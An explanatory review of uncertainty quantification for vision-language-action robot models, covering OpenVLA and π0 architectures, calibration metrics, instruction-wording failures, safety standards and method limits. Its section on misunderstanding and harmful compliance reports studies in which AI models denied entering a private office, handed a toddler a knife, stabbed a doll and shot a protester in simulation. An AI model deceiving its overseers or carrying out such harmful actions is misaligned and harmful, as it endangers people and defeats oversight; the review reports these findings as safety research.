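# Uncertainty quantification in vision-language-action models for robot control

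## How vision-language-action models work and what uncertainty means for them

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and a reading of the robot's own state, and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about images, and training it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. The approach became popular after Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model that generates robot actions directly, in July 2023. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 language model whose breadth impressed researchers two years before ChatGPT was released.

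A VLA usually gives no reliable indication of how much to trust its actions. Zollo and Zemel (2025) made this criticism of the VLAs of the time in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, and Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) made it of newer ones in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Uncertainty quantification aims to provide a numerical estimate of how much to trust either a single action or a whole attempt at a task.

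### From instruction to motor command

Suppose a person types "put the wine bottle on the rack" to a robot arm that runs OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that anyone can download. The model receives that sentence and one image from a camera beside the table. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, two encoders process the image in parallel. SigLIP contributes high-level meaning (there is a bottle here), and DINOv2 contributes finer spatial detail (its neck is at this spot). Each encoder produces 256 vectors, one per patch of the image, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). A small network called the projector then maps the vectors into the space that Llama 2, the language model at the core of OpenVLA, uses to represent words. Llama 2 can then process patches and words as one sequence.

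The output is seven numbers. Three shift the gripper along the x, y and z axes, three rotate it (roll, pitch and yaw), and the last opens or closes it. The first six are changes from the current pose, so each output moves the arm only a little way toward the bottle. A conventional low-level controller turns the numbers into motor commands. It also enforces the robot's velocity limits and joint ranges (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*). Those checks don't test whether the arm is moving toward the right bottle.

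### Two kinds of output

OpenVLA produces its seven numbers as action tokens, symbols from a fixed set that the network predicts as a language model predicts words. For each dimension, the developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions and divided it into 256 bins of equal width. If that range runs from 2 cm left to 2 cm right, each bin covers about 0.16 mm. RT-2 also uses 256 bins per dimension, but spreads them between the smallest and largest values in the data, so a few extreme movements can make every bin wider. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 spare tokens, too few for the 256 bins, so the OpenVLA team overwrote the 256 least-used tokens.

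The network computes a probability for every bin, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and moves on to the next dimension. It does this seven times to produce one movement, so each movement comes with seven probability distributions. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) describes this output stage as essentially a classifier over the vocabulary, which is why confidence measures from image classification and language modeling apply to it. Researchers who want a confidence score from a VLA tend to start with these probabilities, which require no extra computation.

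Using one token per dimension is wasteful when a robot needs dozens of commands a second, because neighboring commands are nearly identical. π0-FAST, a token-based model from the company Physical Intelligence, instead uses a compressed code called FAST. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how FAST rewrites the actions as a sum of waves with a discrete cosine transform, then merges common patterns into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a compression method also used in language models. A few tokens can then cover a longer motion. But a token no longer stands for one dimension at one moment, so its probability is harder to interpret as a measure of uncertainty.

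Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1 generate actions as continuous numbers, without bins. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) attached a separate set of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, to a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert generates an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted together. In π0, each chunk holds 50 actions.

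The method is flow matching. It starts from random noise, 50 actions' worth of meaningless numbers. The action expert computes a velocity for each number, meaning how fast and in which direction to change it, and the chunk moves a small step along. Write A(τ) for the chunk at stage τ, where τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions), o for the observation and v for the learned velocity field. Each step is then

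A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

and π0 takes ten of them, with δ = 0.1. To train v, Black and colleagues take a chunk A from a demonstration, draw noise ε and mix the two as τA + (1 − τ)ε. The network learns to output the velocity that leads from the noise to the demonstration, which is A − ε. (The paper prints this target as ε − A, a sign that does not fit its own integration rule.)

If the action is a single number and people in this situation always moved the gripper 2 cm to the right, noise of −0.5 gives a velocity of 2.5. Each of the ten steps adds 0.25, so the result is 2, as it is from any other starting point. If half of the people moved 2 cm left and half 2 cm right, some starting points flow to −2 and the others to +2. A network that averaged the demonstrations would output 0 and drive the gripper straight ahead, perhaps into the bottle. Flow matching is appealing in large part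 because it can keep distinct options separate. Running the model again with fresh noise gives another plausible chunk, but no chunk comes with a probability. One can compute likelihoods in principle, but Römer and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions.

According to the original π0 paper, the model generates each chunk of actions by denoising, starting from pure noise. Valle and colleagues instead describe the denoising in both π0 and GR00T N1 as refining actions that the network has already proposed.

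Some recent models combine or modify the two designs. *π*0.6* (2025) describes π0.6, a successor to π0.5. The model learns to predict FAST tokens during training and also generates continuous chunks with an action expert of 860 million parameters. The action expert never receives the tokens, so the two predictions are independent. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, replaces the token output with a small network that produces a chunk of continuous numbers, so it has no token probabilities to read.

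### The closed loop and learning by imitation

Once the arm has moved, the camera takes a new image and the model computes the next actions. This cycle is called the closed loop. OpenVLA completes it about six times a second on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. One attempt at the task, from the first image to the end, is called a rollout or episode.

π0 works in longer strides. On the same card one prediction takes 73 milliseconds: 14 to encode the images, 32 to process the observation and 27 for the ten flow steps. Robots that run at 20 commands a second then carry out 16 actions before the next prediction, and robots that run at 50 carry out 25. The arm therefore moves for 0.8 or 0.5 seconds on the strength of one observation. If the bottle slips in that time, the arm completes the old plan first. Black and colleagues tried blending overlapping chunks and dropped the idea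 because it made the policy worse. (A policy is any rule, here the network, that turns observations into actions.) Other teams choose other intervals. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a version of π0.5 that predicts ten actions and replans after five. It builds each new chunk from the last ten executed actions and needs a single integration step where π0 takes ten.

That version ran on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top manipulation tasks on which most uncertainty methods for VLAs have been tested. A typical instruction, from the LIBERO Spatial subset, is to move a black bowl from between a plate and a ramekin onto the plate. A simulator can repeat such a task hundreds of times and automatically record whether the bowl reached the plate. Collecting the same statistics on a real robot takes days of human supervision.

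VLAs acquire their skills mainly by imitation learning. People guide robots through tasks, software records the images and commands, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the recorded actions. OpenVLA's training run made 27 passes through a set of 970,000 such demonstrations. Black and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of recordings for π0. They point out that polished demonstrations alone do not teach a model to recover from mistakes, because such demonstrations rarely contain any.

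The training objective rewards matching the demonstrator and has no term for success, so the model's probabilities don't measure how likely the robot is to complete the task. When OpenVLA assigns 0.9 to a token, it is estimating how likely a demonstrator was to move that way in a similar scene. Whether the bottle ends up on the rack also depends on a hundred further predictions, friction, and the rack's exact position.

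### The leading models in late 2026

Much of the research on uncertainty uses OpenVLA, π0 or π0.5, because their code and weights are public. The strongest models are newer and less accessible. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and describes it as its most capable VLA (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*), but only DeepMind's robotics partners can use it. Its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July and controls entire humanoid robots, while a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps and tracks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

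Physical Intelligence is the other company that comes up often. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) mentions a model called π0.7, and the company has offered its latest models as a hosted service since October 2026 (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers upload data and receive actions, so they presumably can't see the internal signals that several uncertainty methods depend on. Römer and colleagues also count world-action models among current generalist policies. These start from a video model and predict future observations along with the actions.

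DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 with the robot maker Apptronik and with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers, with a success rate of 96%. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. Even with that number, 96% would be an average from which a shift supervisor could expect about one failure in 25 attempts, but could not predict which attempts would fail.

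### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains no matter how much data one collects. If half of the demonstrators grasped the wine bottle by the neck and half by the body, and both grasps work, a perfectly trained policy will split its predictions evenly, and more demonstrations would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If the robot encounters a squat glass decanter, a shape absent from the training data, the network still outputs a grasp, even though its training did not determine what that grasp should be. Demonstrations with decanters would reduce this uncertainty. The unfamiliar decanter may well be a reason to stop the arm, while the robot can proceed with either of two good grasps even when the policy is evenly split between them.

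Römer and colleagues express the distinction through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Imagine several models with different weights that all fit the training data. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies is the aleatoric part, and the epistemic part is what remains:

epistemic uncertainty = H(averaged prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

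If two models each give the neck grasp 50% and the body grasp 50%, their averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy. Each model's own prediction also has 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. If one model instead gives the neck 100% and the other gives the body 100%, the average still has 1 bit of entropy, but each model's prediction has none, so the whole bit is epistemic. Examining only one model would be misleading in both cases, because its prediction is evenly split when either grasp would work and fully confident when the training data did not determine the answer.

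### Measuring whether a confidence score is any good

A robot's operator needs a single number per rollout and some way of checking it. Let C be the confidence that the robot reports and Y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zollo and Zemel define perfect calibration as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c

so that of all rollouts with a confidence of 80%, 80% succeed.

Suppose the robot attempts the wine-bottle task ten times. It reports a confidence of 0.9 before five of the attempts, four of which succeed, and 0.3 before the other five, two of which succeed.

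Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of rollouts with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For example, if one group of five rollouts has a confidence of 0.9 and a success rate of 0.8, and another group of five has a confidence of 0.3 and a success rate of 0.4, both gaps are 0.1 and the ECE is 0.10. With so few rollouts, one more success in the second group would double the ECE.

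The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. At 0.9 confidence, a success adds 0.01 and a failure adds 0.81. At 0.3, a success adds 0.49 and a failure adds 0.09. The total for the ten rollouts is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 2.10, so the Brier score is 2.10 / 10 = 0.21. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Here the risk score is one minus the confidence. Four failures and six successes form 24 pairs. The failure has the higher risk in 12 pairs, the two are equal in 10, and the success has the higher risk in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 10/2) / 24, or 0.71.

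If the robot instead reports its average success rate, 0.6, before every attempt, all ten rollouts fall into one group whose confidence and success rate are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Zollo and Zemel warn of this case because a constant confidence does not distinguish one rollout from another. Every pair is tied, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, and the Brier score worsens to 0.24.

| Confidence before the first five and the other five attempts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
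|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Halving the original numbers triples the ECE but does not change the AUROC, because the order stays the same. Changing them to 0.8 and 0.4 removes the calibration error but does not improve the order. AUROC matters to an operator who can watch only the riskiest attempts and needs to know which those are. ECE matters when the operator must decide whether the risk of a broken bottle justifies calling a colleague, because that decision depends on the probabilities themselves.

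### Three older methods

The standard methods for producing or correcting uncertainty estimates were developed for networks that make one prediction at a time, and they are poorly suited to closed-loop robot control. Most of the newer methods still borrow from them.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Epistemic uncertainty is high where the networks disagree, while agreement presumably means that the data was sufficient to determine the answer. The method requires training and running several networks.

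Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, produces a similar spread of predictions from one network. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at random during training. If dropout stays on after training, repeated predictions from the same input differ slightly, and their variation is the uncertainty estimate.

Temperature scaling, from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, corrects the confidence of a trained classifier. It divides the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The temperature is chosen by testing on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers overconfident probabilities without changing the top-scoring answer.

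## What can go wrong when a robot acts on an unreliable prediction

A language model's wrong sentence does no harm until someone acts on it, but a VLA's wrong action reaches the motors within a fraction of a second, usually before anyone could review it. If the gripper knocks a wine bottle off the table, later predictions cannot undo the spill.

The accident also leaves broken glass in the camera's view. The demonstrators hardly ever recorded such scenes, so the policy must make its next prediction from a kind of input it has had almost no training on.

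Errors can also build up without any visible accident. Suppose OpenVLA makes six predictions a second, and each one moves the gripper 1 mm too far left. Each movement looks normal, but after ten seconds the gripper is 6 cm off course. A policy that has learned to correct its errors would steer back once the gap shows in the image, but demonstrations with few mistakes teach little about how to recover from them.

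*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) calculates that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes daily. How much these mistakes matter depends on how many the robot can undo. If it could undo none, and the mistakes were independent, a task of 50 movements would succeed only 61% of the time.

Anthropic describes a near miss with a robot dog at one of its own events, where two teams competed to program the robot. One team told it to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five meters away. The organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The cause was a human arithmetic mistake, and no VLA was involved. But a robot also carries out an action chunk without using new observations, so action chunks have the same weakness on a smaller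 scale.

### The same request in different words

A robot can also fail because the model misinterprets the instruction. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) measured how much success depends on the instruction's wording. In simulation only, they tested a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO and a π0 fine-tuned on Bridge, a collection of real table-top demonstrations. A language model proposed sets of phrasings that differed by a single edit, such as a swapped noun. Watts and Cui ran each phrasing once in each of 50 object layouts for π0.5, and three times in each of 24 layouts for π0.

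π0.5 turned on the stove in all 50 runs when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only one run when it was "switch on the hot plate".

| Model | Better wording | Success | Worse wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

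These are extreme cases from a deliberate search. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrasings for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they would expect about 21 significant differences by chance. But chance can't explain 50 successes against one. They also excluded eight of 23 significant sets because the less successful phrase might have described more than one object in the scene.

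Ordinary rewordings caused far fewer failures. π0.5 still succeeded 93.6% of the time on average when they were used on ten tasks it had been trained on. Someone could therefore use the robot for weeks before using a phrase that makes it fail, such as "hot plate". The π0 model is more worrying, because its training had already included rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

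Convoluted wording cut π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks it had been trained on. On 18 tasks outside that training, the wording made no measurable difference (52% with standard instructions, 48% with convoluted ones). Watts and Cui suggest that the policy uses language only where it was trained to. They cite LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, on which even nonsensical instructions did not reduce accuracy because the policies repeated memorized movements. A robot that performs just as well with odd phrasing may therefore be ignoring the instruction.

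Other models are similarly sensitive to how instructions are worded. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested three world-action models with two equivalent ways of requesting each placement, and one wording succeeded 12.2 percentage points more often. In the task of placing mustard to the right of a box, one wording worked in 20 of 24 runs and the other in two. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) found that instructions with too little or too much detail also affected π0.5, but it tested only one task, moving an apple to a pan. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), paraphrases made three VLAs fail, but the predicted actions still contained detectable traces of the right task.

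Watts and Cui's remedy is to rewrite the instruction without changing the policy. For π0, they collected 5,453 scored combinations of task and phrasing, mostly from simulated runs and comparisons with recorded demonstrations. A large language model condensed these into 10 to 20 rules, such as never replacing "plate" with "dish". Before the robot moves, another language model rewrites the user's instruction once according to the rules. This takes about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model.

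For π0.5, the rewriting rules raised success on practiced tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% but did not improve it on other tasks. Replacing "hot plate" and similar terms with "stove" raised success by 45 points, but only about nine of the 200 test phrases contained such terms. On tasks not used to develop the rules, π0 had a relative improvement of 16 to 27%, but it started from success rates of 23 to 26% and still failed about seven times in ten. Rewriting instructions removes wording known to cause failures, but the robot still cannot signal when it receives an instruction it can't handle.

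### Misunderstanding, harmful compliance and dishonesty

In December 2026 Anthropic published a study of its general-purpose Claude models controlling a robot. The models, which are not VLAs, take in text and images and issue commands through whatever interface the experimenters provide. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had tested interfaces ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions, on machines that included a real robot dog.

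*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when a scenario was described in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures and warn that these are not real-world rates. The gap between text and simulation is more useful than the rates themselves, because a developer who tests only in text would miss most of these failures.

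Bhamidipaty and colleagues treat the knife case as a failure of understanding. An uncertainty estimate could help there if it rises when the model has misread the scene. In the office case, a better estimate would not have made Fable 5.1's answer honest, because the model had at least a suspicion of what had happened and did not report it. Any confidence that a model states in words also calls for caution, because it is only as reliable as the model's honesty.

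A robot may also understand a harmful request and carry it out. The company Robocurve tested this in September 2026 with RoboHarm, a set of five hazardous tasks for a pair of real robot arms. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and one VLA, MolmoAct2, each had 20 trials at each task. In one task, the objects were bread and a baby doll, and the instruction was to stab the one that was not the bread. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by Fable 5.1 on the doll task. The 97% in the headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, refers only to GPT-6 Astra.

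A confidence score for task success does not measure whether the task is a good idea. GPT-6 Astra stabbed the doll in 17 of 20 trials, so a perfectly calibrated probability of success would have been 0.85, which most operators would read as permission to go ahead. MolmoAct2 completed only six of its 100 tasks, so the same measure would have stopped it almost every time, but only because it was clumsy. Popular AI points out that this low completion rate doesn't make MolmoAct2 safe, because the model could not refuse in words and often just fumbled.

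RoboHarm is small, with one wording per task, and its records don't fully establish whether the appliances had power or what the containers held, but it does show that the arms attempted the movements. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a simulated test in which the harm was plainly a model's choice. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6, whose only job was to deliver a package, shot a protester who blocked the entrance and then continued the delivery. Three of the five models never shot anyone. Better uncertainty estimates almost certainly would not change such results, though better refusal training might.

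### What physical safeguards catch

Industrial robots have safeguards that work no matter which program chooses the movements. The main international standard for them is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself and its second part the finished installation. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists several of the safety functions in the second part:

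- An emergency stop ends all hazardous machine functions.
- A protective stop ends the hazardous functions that a protective device controls. A light curtain, for instance, can trigger it when someone steps through.
- A reduced-speed function limits the robot to at most 250 mm per second.

All of these are mandatory. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* also covers two methods for robots that work near people. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm as a person approaches, and power and force limiting limits the force of a collision to avoid injury. Many controllers also check for collisions by comparing the planned path with a model of the surroundings, and they reject any movement that would hit something.

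These measures can prevent a lot of harm from a bad prediction. If a VLA suddenly swings the arm toward a worker, a protective stop can halt it whatever the cause. But the robot can still cause damage while staying within the limits. Even at 250 mm per second, an arm can travel 20 cm in the 0.8 seconds that π0 may leave between predictions, which is enough to push a glass off a table.

The safeguards measure speed, distance and force, which don't show whether the robot is holding the right object. A robot that slowly hands a knife to a toddler, with a light grip and a smooth path, can satisfy every safeguard. So can a robot that gently lowers a power bank into a pot of water, as GPT-6 Astra did in 14 of 20 RoboHarm trials. An emergency stop would work in both cases, but only if someone is watching and realizes in time what is about to happen. Even a successful run can involve careless movements,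 which the usual success rates don't record.

One way to close this gap is to have another model check what the robot is about to do. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) proposes separate checks for the task as a whole, each action and each irreversible operation. The checking model takes the scene as input, so it could in principle detect both the knife and the toddler. In tests with six general-purpose models on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, the system reduced harm for every model and only slightly lowered the number of tasks completed. However, the checker is also a learned model and can misinterpret the scene. Checking each action is also less practical for a VLA that sends dozens of commands a second than for a model that issues them occasionally.

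### Standards and law

ISO 10218 sets reliability requirements for safety functions. By default, a protective stop must reach performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This limit applies to the sensors, circuits and software that stop the robot. IBF Solutions' list of safety functions gives no comparable limit for the program that chooses the movements, and none of the listed functions depends on that program's confidence. A manufacturer can therefore run a VLA on a compliant arm without measuring the VLA's uncertainty.

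This may be partly because work on the ISO 10218 revision began well before RT-2 appeared in 2023. The revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025).

ISO 10218 also leaves out many of the places where a general-purpose robot would be most useful. It excludes household products, medical and healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the same safety principles can be applied to other robots, but the standard doesn't require this. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Some of these will work in factories, where ISO 10218 is relevant,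 but the standard doesn't cover a robot that brings things to a toddler at home.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 20, 2027, requires an independent assessment of systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. This requirement does not seem to apply to a VLA that only moves objects, on a robot with conventional stops and speed limits. It is also debatable whether a network whose weights no longer change after delivery counts as self-evolving.

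Another provision, which may matter more for VLAs, is that the control system of an autonomous machine must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot that fetches a knife when someone asked for a spoon arguably breaks this rule, even if its arm never leaves the permitted area. But the regulation does not set a confidence level below which the robot must stop, so manufacturers have to find their own way to show that a robot that accepts almost any instruction will keep to its task.

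## Why standard uncertainty methods do not carry over to robots

Manufacturers who must show that a robot keeps to its task could use a reliable confidence estimate as evidence. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling produce such estimates for image classifiers, but classifiers are an unusually easy case, and almost none of what makes them easy is true of a VLA that controls a robot. A classifier is small enough to copy and outputs a probability for every class. Each photograph has one right label and does not affect the next one. A developer can test the classifier on 10,000 labeled photographs in minutes, and its mistakes cause no damage.

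### Copies of a large model

Each copy of OpenVLA in a deep ensemble takes up 14 GB, because it has 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. Five copies need about 70 GB for the weights alone, almost three times the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090. Training the copies is even more demanding. Römer and colleagues consider it too expensive to pre-train several generalist policies from scratch, so they fine-tune one pre-trained policy several times on the same data, in a different order each time. Because these copies come from the same policy, they may well agree on a mistake they all inherited.

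Monte Carlo dropout needs only one set of weights, but it has to run the network repeatedly for each estimate. OpenVLA makes about six predictions a second, so ten runs in sequence would leave the arm without a new command for more than a second and a half. Ensembles and dropout both approximate a Bayesian calculation that would consider every possible setting of the weights and give more influence to those that fit the data better. According to *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the exact calculation is intractable for large pre-trained models because it requires an integral over all their parameters.

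Smaller ensembles need less computation. In tests on a real robot by Römer and colleagues, two policies detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 73%, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. The second policy added 89 milliseconds to each prediction, making it take 1.53 times as long as with a single policy. Four policies reached 78% but took 2.48 times as long as one. The fastest version, which randomly perturbs the weights of a single policy and takes fewer samples, added 29 milliseconds and reached 68%.

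In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from a single policy. They measure how far an observation lies from the training data in the policy's internal representation. In simulation, their scores were about as useful as those of a two-policy ensemble and up to 50 times faster to compute. However, they tested only SmolVLA, which has 550 million parameters.

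*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 MB of statistics about the policy instead of a second policy of 1.2 GB. On a data-center processor, its better variant took 1.85 seconds per decision on π0.5, and the fastest of the five other single-policy estimators tested took 0.5 seconds. π0 leaves only 0.5 to 0.8 seconds between predictions. Memory is therefore much less of a problem than one would expect from the 70 GB, but speed still depends heavily on the method.

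### No probabilities to read

Temperature scaling adjusts probabilities, so it has nothing to work on in a flow-matching policy, which outputs velocities. One can recover a likelihood by tracking how the flow squeezes or stretches the space around a chunk on its way from noise to finished actions. In the notation used earlier for π0,

log p(A(1)) = log p(A(0)) − ∫ div v(A(τ), o) dτ, with τ from 0 to 1

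where p is the probability density at each stage. The divergence, div v, adds up how quickly each component of the velocity changes as its own coordinate changes. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions of seven numbers each, so a chunk has 350 coordinates. The exact divergence takes one backward pass through the action expert for each coordinate, at each of ten steps, which makes 3,500 passes for a single chunk. Random approximations are cheaper but noisy. One of the two estimators by Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues computes derivatives of this kind, and it needed 11 seconds per decision on SmolVLA.

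Even a likelihood that took no extra computation would be of limited use. Like a token probability, it measures how closely an action resembles the demonstrations, not how likely it is to succeed. It is also a density, so its value changes when the action's units change from centimeters to meters.

SmolVLA still processes language tokens, and Römer and colleagues tried those as a substitute. They ranked tasks by uncertainty and compared the ranking with success rates. A score of 1 would mean success always fell as uncertainty rose. The average entropy of the language tokens scored 0.10 and their perplexity, a related measure, scored −0.04, so neither was much better than a random ranking.

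Uncertainty methods from image generation do not carry over well either. BayesDiff, which estimates uncertainty in diffusion models, passes a mean and a variance through each generation step. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that when BayesDiff is applied to flow matching, the reported uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, even though the model has had no further training.

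Most researchers now avoid likelihoods and instead either compare the velocity fields of several models or train a detector on a policy's internal features. Both approaches give useful warnings of failure, but an operator who wants a probability of success still has to calibrate their scores against real outcomes.

### Spread that does not mean ignorance

A classifier that splits its probability between "cat" and "dog" is probably unsure, but a robot policy that splits its probability between two good grasps of a bottle may have learned its task perfectly. Using an ensemble is supposed to distinguish ignorance from a choice between valid actions, but a carelessly built ensemble can't do this.

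Suppose two identical policies each move the gripper 2 cm left half the time and 2 cm right the other half. If each draws one action from fresh noise, the two actions will be 4 cm apart half the time. An ensemble that compares sampled actions would then measure strong disagreement between identical models. Comparing the models' predicted velocities at the same point largely avoids this problem. Römer and colleagues found a similar problem in FastWAM, a world-action model with 6 billion parameters. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the distance between sampled actions scored −0.12 and the entropy of the action chunks scored −0.29, so FastWAM tended to succeed slightly more often on tasks where its actions varied more.

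A policy can be uncertain about actions that have no effect on the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm is moving. A policy that imitates them faithfully will be uncertain about the gripper. The paper's formal version has two decisions. The expert always makes the first correctly, which guarantees success, and makes the second effectively by coin toss. A perfect copy of the expert has confidence 1 in the first action and 0.5 in the second. The average is 0.75 and the product is 0.5, but the true probability of success is 1.

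A policy's lack of knowledge about a situation does not guarantee failure either. A common way to detect this lack of knowledge is to flag any observation that looks unlike the training data, but most of these alarms are false when the policy can cope with changes such as a new tablecloth or an extra piece of fruit. Römer and colleagues tested two such detectors, which correctly left only 58% and 54% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 81% for ensembles that compare velocities. Scores from a single model's predictions also sometimes rise in unfamiliar situations, but Keller and colleagues caution that the link between these scores and unfamiliarity is indirect.

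### One label for thousands of predictions

Temperature scaling requires labels for which predictions were right, but in a robot task usually only the whole attempt can be labeled, as a success or a failure. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, ran OpenVLA once from each of 500 starting positions in LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and recorded 202,906 steps. At each step the model predicts seven action tokens, each with its own probability distribution, so there were about 2,800 distributions for every label.

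The simplest way to label steps is to give each one the label of its rollout. This mislabels good actions that came before a mistake. If the robot grasps a bottle well and then drops it, the grasp also counts as a failure. Experts can label each step instead. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) did this for *INSIGHT* and found it slow and subjective, since two people may disagree about whether a small movement contributes to the task.

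It is also unclear how to combine the hundreds of confidence values from a rollout into one score. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* that average entropy did not distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones on LIBERO-10, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. For example, a failed attempt of 400 steps might have an entropy of 1 bit except for ten steps at 4 bits, when the gripper slips. Its average would be 1.075 bits, so a successful attempt with a constant 1.1 bits would look riskier. Taking the highest value was even worse in their tests, because successful attempts also contain brief spikes.

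Two groups have made progress on this problem. Tang and colleagues look for short periods of high uncertainty. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a predictor to match its estimate at each step to its own estimate one step later, with the actual outcome as the final target. Reinforcement learning has long used this technique to predict future rewards. The technique makes better use of each label but doesn't increase their number.

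### Steps that influence each other

A robot's actions affect the images it sees next, whereas misclassifying one photograph does not affect the next. If a robot fails to grasp a bottle at step 50 of 400, the images from the remaining 350 steps all show an empty gripper because of that one failure. A developer who treated those steps as independent samples would greatly overestimate how precisely the method had been tested.

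Godwin avoids this mistake by counting starting positions, which leaves a test set of 100. CalVLA retrains OpenVLA so that its confidence is higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. CalVLA beat a small linear detector, which reads the unmodified model's internal features, by 0.096 in AUROC. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so even an advantage of this size may be due to chance.

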